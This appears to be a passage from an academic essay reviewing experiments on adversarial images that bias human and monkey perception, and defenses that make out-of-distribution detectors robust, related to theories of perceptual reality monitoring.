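Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make their stand-in for human vision more realistic. They attacked ten networks at once and gave each a first layer that blurs the image toward its edges, as the eye does. They altered pictures of cats so that the networks would label them as dogs, and did the same with other pairs, such as spiders and snakes. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is four times the common limit and enough for people to notice. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing, and chose between the two labels.

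Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognize, so some trials used the same perturbation flipped upside down as a control. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks outside the ten stand-ins on 57 to 89 percent of images, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 percent.

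People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported an average increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, apparently using the same data.

In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. Participants might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted label more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations biased them toward that label and didn't just make the pictures less clear.

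People with unlimited time were mostly not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that the networks lacked, and these may correct the error given enough time. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, which an attack on networks without feedback would not produce.

### Small biases without time pressure

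Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, the range common in attacks on networks. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side. In the most informative experiment, one version of an omelet might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the version that looked more like a truck in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would choose the same one in both kinds of block and show no overall bias.

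Averaged over all budgets, the 389 participants were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely than chance to choose the version that the attack predicted. Even at a budget of 2/255, they chose it 52 percent of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to design the images did so 85.3 percent of the time. These rates correspond to a signal detection sensitivity (*d*′) of 0.07 for people and 1.48 for the network, so the perturbation moved people's evidence about a twentieth as far as the network's, relative to the noise. Part of the gap comes from participants who weren't paying attention.

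Such a small shift matters only when the rest of the image favors neither answer. People made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered image, even at 16/255. But an attack on an undefended detector usually overrides everything else in the image.

The effect also depended on the choice of stand-in. In a direct comparison at 16/255, people chose images designed with a vision transformer as more like the target 60 to 63 percent of the time, over images designed with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people were somewhat more likely to choose images whose perturbations contained stronger edges. A better stand-in might therefore have a larger effect.

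### Understanding an error without making it

People can sometimes tell why a network made a mistake without making it themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that networks had mislabelled. In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess the network's label. One set contained abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74 percent of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, the network's was among their five most popular answers for 63 percent of the images, compared with 10.4 percent by chance.

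Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as color. In their experiments, agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and labels.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could interpret tiny changes spread across a whole photograph, perhaps because the eye can't resolve them. They also point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. Neither a classifier that must pick a label nor a person in a forced-choice experiment can report that difference. Their results suggest that people and networks sometimes respond to the same features, but not that the images deceived anyone.

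### Images that change what people report

Much larger effects appear when the stand-in is a robust network, one whose training included attacked images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among nine animal categories. They limited the perturbation's overall size,

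$$\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le 30,$$

instead of the change to each pixel value. With 150,528 values per image, this allows a typical change of about 20/255. Random changes of this size don't stop people from recognizing the object, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same measure.

Images designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the images were designed with a robust network, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, didn't work. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effects didn't depend on very brief viewing. The perturbation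 still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as a similar robust network.

These people may not have been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake because viewers with unlimited time still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues didn't run that test, and their robust networks often added recognizable parts of the target animal. If an altered picture of a dog now partly depicts a bird, someone who answers "bird" may be describing it reasonably well. Chen and colleagues' assumption that a small change can't alter what an image shows would then fail for these images. An attack on an ordinary detector differs because people see no change in the content.

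### Getting closer to the brain

An attacker can build a better stand-in for the brain by recording from neurons. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, modeled 22 face-selective neurons in a monkey and used the model to alter human faces so that the neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. For comparison, they also used a generative network trained to turn human faces into monkey faces. The largest changes to pixel values were typically about 28 out of 255.

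Two monkeys looked at the images without having to classify them. The researchers trained a separate program to tell human from monkey faces using the monkeys' neural activity, and it was about 98 percent accurate on unaltered faces. When the changes were largest, it classified 19 percent of the human faces altered with the neuron model as monkeys, and 21 percent of those altered with the generative network. The 19 percent result is more convincing, because the generative network's changes still succeeded 16 percent of the time when the researchers turned them upside down, while no other control exceeded 4 percent. Images designed to fool ordinary networks had almost no effect.

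Yuan and colleagues also showed such images to people for 1.5 seconds each, and the people's answers closely followed the responses of the monkeys' neurons. So knowledge of a primate's neurons helped the attack, but even the best method failed on most human faces. The attacker's knowledge of the neurons was still poor, because the model explained only about 40 percent of the variation in their responses to ordinary images and didn't predict their responses to altered images well.

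The responses of individual neurons can be much easier to change. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked primate neurons directly and found them about as vulnerable as adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects. They fitted a network to the recordings overnight and showed the monkeys new, nearly imperceptibly altered images the next day. One recording site produced 54 to 294 spikes per second for ordinary images but averaged 514 for the altered ones. However, the monkeys didn't report what they saw, and the rest of the brain might discount an unusual response at a few sites.

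Testing people only with images designed for classifiers doesn't show that images designed to fool people would fail. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) is the best illustration. The researchers made 1,008 images that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

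| Who predicted a person's answer | Which networks the images targeted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Four robust networks | The predicting network and one other | 49–51% |
| The same four networks | Two of the other networks | 65–72% |
| 17 further robust networks | None of these 17 | 61–73% |
| The majority of other people | Any of the four networks | About 86% |

The low figures in the first row partly follow from the design, because two networks that disagree can't both be right. But according to Reznik and colleagues' simulations, a single network that saw as people do could still have predicted more than 85 percent of the answers to images designed against it. Each network looked fairly humanlike until an attack targeted it. People have rarely faced images designed for their own visual systems, so they may have weaknesses that nobody has found.

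Robust networks are imperfect stand-ins for biological vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how closely two systems' evidence for a category agrees from image to image. Robust networks had a correlation of 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with neurons in monkeys' visual areas, slightly lower than ordinary networks' correlation with those neurons.

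But attackers' ignorance of the target probably doesn't explain all of the human advantage. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), researchers trained networks to classify images while also matching recorded activity in human visual areas. These networks resisted attacks better than both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained to match activity from the wrong images. Matching higher visual areas helped more than matching the primary visual cortex. An attacker can compute the gradients of such networks, so something in how the brain represents images seems to provide real protection.

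For classification, then, people and networks differ in their degree of susceptibility to designed changes. Such changes can bias human perception, but changes as small as those that reverse a detector's output have had only slight effects on people. No one knows how much of this gap would remain under a direct attack on human perception.

### Fooling the judgment of what is real

Someone who labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog is wrong about the animal but still takes it to be a picture on a screen. The classification experiments therefore don't test reality monitoring. They also differ from out-of-distribution detection, because people had to choose one of the listed labels and couldn't reject the image.

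A study of brain stimulation in monkeys, *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. The researchers used a virus to make neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex sensitive to light, then implanted tiny lamps that could activate about a cubic millimeter of tissue. The picture a monkey was looking at changed for 150 milliseconds, and in half of the trials a lamp also lit up. The monkey earned a reward for correctly reporting whether the lamp had lit.

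When the changing pictures first appeared, both monkeys reported stimulation in nearly 40 percent of the trials without stimulation. They learned the difference within a day. A program then looked for picture changes that would fool them again. It had no gradient and could only observe the monkeys' answers, which makes searching over individual pixels impractical. If changing one pixel value altered the chance of a "yes" by 0.001, it would take 250,000 trials just to make the standard error as small as the effect, because the standard error of a proportion near one half is 0.5/√*n* after *n* trials. Testing 3,072 values this way would take 768 million trials.

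Shahbazi and colleagues made the search manageable by varying the features of an image generator instead of pixels. Their program kept the changes that caused the most false reports and varied them further. This took 30,000 to 50,000 trials, whereas an attack on a detector can need only ten gradient steps. By the end, the program typically had a picture that a monkey reported as stimulation about 70 percent of the time, even though the animal lost its reward for doing so. Random changes caused false reports 3 to 6 percent of the time.

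This looks like a false rejection, because the monkeys mistook a real change on the screen for activity that the experimenters had caused in their brains. But they may have learned what stimulation looks like and reported it whenever they saw something similar, without judging whether anything was real. Stronger stimulation led to pictures with larger changes, which suggests that appearance mattered. The changes could also be obvious, as when a dog stuck out its tongue. If the picture and the lamp produce nearly the same brain activity, confusing them is more like being fooled by an electrode that imitates a real signal than like a detector's error under attack.

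Gershman proposed a more direct approach in 2019. Researchers could use neural networks that process natural images to predict which images will cause reality-monitoring errors or make people overconfident about what they see at the edge of vision. None of the experiments described here tests this proposal. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) makes a related comparison between generative models and people's ratings of how natural an image looks, using scenes with inconsistent lighting and faces with inverted eyes and mouths. But people can find a face grotesque without doubting that it is in front of them.

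One test could adapt Dijkstra and Fleming's experiments with stripes. Researchers would use a network to make small changes to a clearly visible picture so that it resembled an internally generated signal. They would show it to people who were imagining the same object, and ask whether a picture had been on the screen or only in their imagination. As a control, they would apply the same change upside down. The opposite test, altering static until people reported a picture, would be harder to interpret because the alteration might add a faint picture that people were right to report.

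If people called the altered pictures imaginary much more often than the controls, this would suggest that human reality monitoring shares some of the detectors' weakness, and would be better evidence for it than stabilized images or motion-induced blindness. If the altered pictures had no effect, the monitor might be robust, or the network might again be a poor model of the brain.

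## Whether detectors can be made robust, and at what cost

Nearly all the detectors that attackers have easily fooled were trained only on unaltered images, so their fragility may come from how they were trained rather than from a flaw inherent to detectors. Researchers have tested this by training detectors on adversarially altered images, or by changing how detectors compute their scores, and then attacking them again.

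### Training on attacked images

Chen and colleagues, who showed that changes of 1/255 can defeat ordinary detectors, also proposed a defense, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). It trains a classifier on labelled familiar images and on a large collection of outliers, and attacks both during training. For each familiar image, projected gradient descent looks for the perturbation that makes the classifier least sure of the correct label. For each outlier, it looks for the one that makes the classifier's probabilities most uneven. The network then adjusts its weights θ to do better on the altered images:

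$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}H\big(F_\theta(\bar{x}+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)<sub>y</sub> is the probability the network gives the correct label *y*, *x̄* is an outlier, and λ is a weight, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. *H* is the average of −log *p* over all classes and is lowest when the probabilities are equal. With ten classes, *H* is 2.30 if each has a probability of 10 percent, and 4.15 if one has 91 percent and the others 1 percent each. After training, a confidence-based score such as the maximum softmax probability can serve as the familiarity score.

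An example with two cues shows why this can work. Suppose that shape and fine texture each separate familiar images from outliers by 2 units on average, and that each varies independently within a group with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can shift the shape cue by only 0.3 but the texture cue by 3. A detector that adds the cues has an AUROC of 0.98 without an attack and 0.10 when the attacker alters both groups. A detector that uses shape alone has an AUROC of 0.92 without the attack and 0.84 with it. Ordinary training favors using both cues because both are informative, but training on attacked images favors dropping texture because the attack reverses the texture difference between the groups. The resulting detector is more robust but performs worse on unaltered images, where texture would have helped.

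At a budget of 1/255, ALOE worked well with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. When both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked, its AUROC was 0.913, or 0.927 when Chen and colleagues combined it with ODIN's adjustments, while the best undefended detector fell to 0.343. On unaltered images, ALOE with ODIN matched that detector at 0.985. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, ALOE with ODIN scored 0.858 without an attack, compared with 0.901 for the undefended detector, and only 0.666 under attack.

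Attacking the outliers during training made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked familiar images alone gave an AUROC of 0.667 under attack. Adding unaltered outliers raised it to 0.784, and attacking those outliers as well raised it to 0.913. But at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, ALOE with ODIN still accepted 42 percent of the attacked outliers.

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE with a budget of 8/255 and attacked the detector's score with the same budget. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.843 without an attack, 0.664 under attacks on familiar images, 0.538 under attacks on outliers, and 0.287 under attacks on both. Chen and colleagues had also attacked the detector's score, so the biggest difference between the two studies was probably the budget, which was now eight times as large. ALOE can thus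 protect a detector against very small changes and still fail against moderate ones.

### Robust features and generated outliers

Azizmalayeri and colleagues thought ALOE failed partly because no collection of example outliers covers every input a detector might receive. Their method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), adapts OpenGAN to supply more varied outliers.

ATD starts with a classifier already trained on attacked images. Removing its last layer leaves a network *f* that turns an image into a list of fairly robust features. A generator *G* learns to turn random numbers *z* into similar lists. Imitating features is easier than imitating whole images, so *G* can cover a wider range of possible outliers. A discriminator *D* learns to give high scores to the features of familiar images, and low scores to generated features and the features of real outliers, which here were photographs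 of food.

Projected gradient descent perturbs the familiar images and the food photographs throughout the discriminator's training. It leaves the generated features alone, because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator. The objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\min_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(f(\bar{x}+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big],$$

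where α, set to 0.5, balances real outliers against generated ones. If the discriminator gives a familiar image 0.9 but an attack can lower this to 0.3, only the 0.3 counts in training.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ATD had an AUROC of 0.943 without an attack. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, its AUROC was 0.837 when only familiar images were attacked, 0.862 when only outliers were attacked, and 0.693 when both were attacked. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.877 to 0.553 when both were attacked. These attacks ran for 100 steps, ten times as many as those on the other detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried perturbations they had designed against seven other detectors, and ATD's AUROC stayed above 0.86. These perturbations might have done more damage if ATD had resisted the direct attack only because its gradients were uninformative.

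The robust features were essential in this design, because training the discriminator on attacked images could not make up for fragile ones. When the researchers replaced the robust features with features from an ordinary classifier, the AUROC under the double attack was 0.029 despite that training. It was 0.511 with robust features and a discriminator trained only on unaltered images.

ATD resembles Gershman's account of the brain, in which a discriminator learns to tell perception from a generator's simulations. ATD's generator produces features without an image, somewhat as imagination activates the visual system without light entering the eye. But OpenGAN also trains a discriminator against a generator, and it fails under attack, so this training isn't what makes ATD robust. A brain with a generator and a discriminator would presumably also need robust perceptual features.

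### Guarantees against every attack within a budget

A detector may survive an attack only because the attacker searched badly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe how all the units in a layer may output zero for an altered outlier, so that the gradient vanishes and the search stops. They therefore calculate a limit on what any attack could achieve.

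Their method, interval bound propagation, follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 with weights of 1 and −2, and ε is 0.1. The inputs can then lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3. Their weighted sum is lowest at 0.4 − 2 × 0.3, or −0.2, and highest at 0.6 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.4. A rectified unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so its output lies between 0 and 0.4 whatever the attacker does. The next layer takes these output ranges as its inputs. In general, if input *i* lies between *l<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>*, the weighted sum is at most

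$$\sum_{w_i>0}w_i u_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i l_i,$$

and exchanging *l<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>* gives the lower limit.

At the last layer, the method limits how far one logit can exceed another, which limits the classifier's confidence. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the largest probability is at most 1/(1 + 9*e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.23.

The ranges are always valid but often far too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on one another. If two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 0.4, their difference is always zero, yet the method allows anything from −0.4 to 0.4. This excess width grows over many layers, and for ordinary networks the bounds guaranteed nothing. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the network to lower the upper bound on its confidence around outliers.

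The certificate guarantees that no perturbation within ε can raise the classifier's confidence in a particular outlier above a calculated limit. It doesn't cover familiar images, so an attacker could still cause false rejections by perturbing those. The value of ε was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 (about 2.6/255), 0.03 for house numbers and 0.3 for handwritten digits. The guaranteed AUROC compares the scores of unaltered familiar images with the calculated limits for the outliers.

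When house numbers were the familiar images and CIFAR-10 photographs were the outliers, the AUROC was 0.997 without an attack and provably at least 0.981 under any attack within the budget on the outliers. Telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was much harder, partly because the training outliers, a collection of 50 million small images from the web, still included images from CIFAR-10's classes. Forcing low confidence around every training outlier also reduced confidence in familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced low confidence around only the easiest outliers in each batch.

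| Share of training outliers with an enforced limit | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0.000 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A stronger guarantee means worse performance on unaltered images. Adversarial training on outliers without any bounds scored 0.907 without an attack and 0.745 under the strongest attack tried, but it gave no guarantee. A designer has to choose between a higher score that a better attack might lower and a lower one guaranteed against any attack within the budget. The classifier loses little accuracy. With the limit on 80 percent of outliers, it labelled 90.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network. Certifying a classifier's labels reduces accuracy far more, and an earlier network with labels certified at 2/255 was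 only 71.2 percent accurate.

Randomized smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee, and works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the resulting labels. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the size of change within which the winning label can't lose:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

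Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>1</sub> is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, *p*<sub>2</sub> is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.1 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, *r* is about 0.13. Like the limit that Gaziv and colleagues used, *r* limits the perturbation's overall size rather than the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a size of 1.74, more than thirteen times the certified amount.

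### Recent defenses

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tried to make a detector undo perturbations. Their method, AROS, begins with a classifier that has trained on attacked familiar images. It fits a bell curve to the features of each class and samples unlikely points from these curves as fake outliers, so it needs no real ones. It then lets the features *z* change over time according to

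$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z),$$

where *h* is a trained network. A point *z*\* where *h* is zero is an equilibrium, because features that start there stay there. An equilibrium is stable in the strong sense that AROS aims for if features that start close enough to it stay nearby and eventually return. If *h*(*z*) is −2(*z* − *z*\*), for example, a disturbance of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.07 after one unit of time. Training encourages familiar images and fake outliers to settle at different stable points, and a final layer keeps those points far apart and computes the score.

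This kind of stability is local, so if a perturbation moves the features close enough to the wrong equilibrium, the same process carries them the rest of the way. Training also encourages stability without guaranteeing it, so AROS has no certified perturbation budget. Still, adding the stability terms raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 under attack from 0.176 to 0.801. Even with features from an ordinary classifier, AROS scored 0.567, so later processing can sometimes compensate for fragile features better than ATD's discriminator did.

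Mirzaei and Mathis also tested ALOE and ATD on this task. They attacked both groups with a budget of 8/255, first with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent and then with a stronger attack that adapts to the detector. In a separate test, they added random noise.

| Detector | No attack | 1,000-step attack | Adaptive attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.545 |
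| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 | 0.592 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 | 0.843 |

ATD did much worse here than in its original test, where it kept 0.693. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute this mainly to the original test averaging over several sets of outliers, including handwritten digits, that are easy to tell from CIFAR-10. The defenses therefore can't be ranked by comparing scores from different tests.

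The sharpness-aware defense that Li and colleagues published in 2025 illustrates the problem. It also trains on attacked familiar images without outliers, and it searches for network weights that keep working when they change slightly. At a budget of 8/255, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under ten steps of projected gradient descent. These scores are much higher than those of AROS, but the test was probably easier. In the same test, ATD kept an AUROC of 0.796 and an undefended entropy-based score fell only to 0.480, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues had pushed undefended transformers almost to zero. Li and colleagues used attacks from a standard toolbox and don't describe adapting them to the detection score.

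In May 2026, Stoica and colleagues introduced ROSS, which needs no retraining. It combines the median score *S* of 25 noisy copies of an image with a measure of how much the 25 scores vary, their typical distance *m* from the median. Familiar images tend to have steadier scores, so ROSS rewards steadiness, but only if *S* is above a level *c* that 95 percent of familiar images exceed:

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(c,S)+\max(0,S-c)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{m}\right).$$

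Suppose *c* is 0.6, *S* is 0.8 and λ is 0.05, the value the researchers used. The final score is 1.0 if *m* is 0.05 and 0.85 if *m* is 0.2. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps a score of 0.5 however steady that score is, because an outlier's score can also be steady while low.

With GEN as the underlying score and CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ROSS had an average AUROC of 0.847 without an attack. At 8/255, this fell to 0.569 under attacks on familiar images and 0.543 under attacks on outliers, compared with 0.260 and 0.035 for GEN alone. Stoica and colleagues didn't report attacks on both groups at once, and their main attacks targeted GEN rather than ROSS itself. An attack that targeted ROSS did slightly less damage, but they ran it only at 4/255 and with five noisy copies. ROSS uses noise, as randomized smoothing does, but has no certificate of robustness.

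### What robustness costs

Robust detectors are usually worse on ordinary images. Without an attack, ATD's AUROC is 0.943, compared with 0.971 for OpenGAN and 0.995 for the best transformer in the same test. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) trained one network design in 56 ways and applied 21 detectors to each version, without attacks. The adversarially trained versions classified familiar images less accurately than the baseline, and among versions no more accurate than the baseline, lower accuracy tended to go with weaker detection. Training methods that raised accuracy above the baseline also tended to weaken detection slightly.

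ROSS shows the trade-off most directly, because an engineer can adjust the balance by changing the amount of noise. These are its results on CIFAR-10 with GEN.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Attack on outliers, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

Whether the extra noise is worth adding depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share *q* of the outliers, the overall AUROC is (1 − *q*) times the AUROC without an attack plus *q* times the AUROC under attack. Noise of 0.1 gives a higher overall AUROC than the more fragile setting of 0.025 only if *q* is above about 15 percent.

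Training a detector to accept altered familiar images can also conflict with training it to reject altered outliers. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking familiar points during training made the discriminator accept a wider region around them. Attacking nearby outliers shrank that region, which helped the discriminator reject altered outliers but made it more likely to reject altered familiar points too.

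Some defenses need example outliers, and may not work on outliers of other kinds. ALOE and the interval-bound method drew theirs from a collection of 80 million images. ATD needed fewer, but also used a set of house-number images to choose the best version of its discriminator. AROS shows that real outliers aren't essential, since adding them raised its AUROC under attack only from 0.801 to 0.816. But its fake outliers come from unlikely regions of the classifier's feature space, and real outliers don't always fall there, as the overlap between dogs and cats showed.

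A defense also covers only the changes its designers planned for. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes this point about certificates, which guarantee a constant prediction only within a specified set of changes. A certificate at 2.6/255 does not cover a change of 8/255. Nor does it cover moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which people would barely notice but which can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. Adversarial training has similar limits. When Li and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, their detector's AUROC fell by about 7 points and the share of outliers it accepted doubled. ALOE and ATD were trained on designed changes, but both fell below 0.6 when Mirzaei and Mathis added random noise. That failure may matter more for a reality monitor, because noise is much more common than attacks.

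### What robustness would mean for each view

Even if being fooled disqualifies a detector, these defenses are evidence that not every detector is disqualified. AROS still ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly at an attack budget where undefended detectors rank almost none correctly. Its score is therefore more likely to depend on visible differences between images, but robustness can't prove that the score tracks the right thing, since a constant score is also perfectly robust. If every attempt at robustness had failed, or had destroyed performance on ordinary images, this would have suggested that image detectors have little to use except fragile patterns, and would have strengthened the case against all of them.

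The results partly fit the view that PRM predicts such errors. An undefended detector works as if nobody designs its inputs to fool it, and training on attacked images corrects that assumption. But the human errors that Michel describes mostly come from a misplaced criterion, while ATD needed different perceptual features as well as a new discriminator. Robust detectors also reduce the need to excuse the errors, since an engineer who wants a reality monitor could build a better one. Failure to make detectors robust would not have supported this view much either, since PRM doesn't predict that tiny changes can always reverse a monitor's output.

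On the view that a detector's role determines whether it meets HOT-3, making the detector robust changes little. A certified limit on an outlier's score doesn't connect that score to beliefs, so a robust detector that only raises a flag is no closer to meeting HOT-3. Robustness would matter once a system relied on the detector, but if attacks were rare, the ROSS detector with less noise would still be the more reliable monitor.
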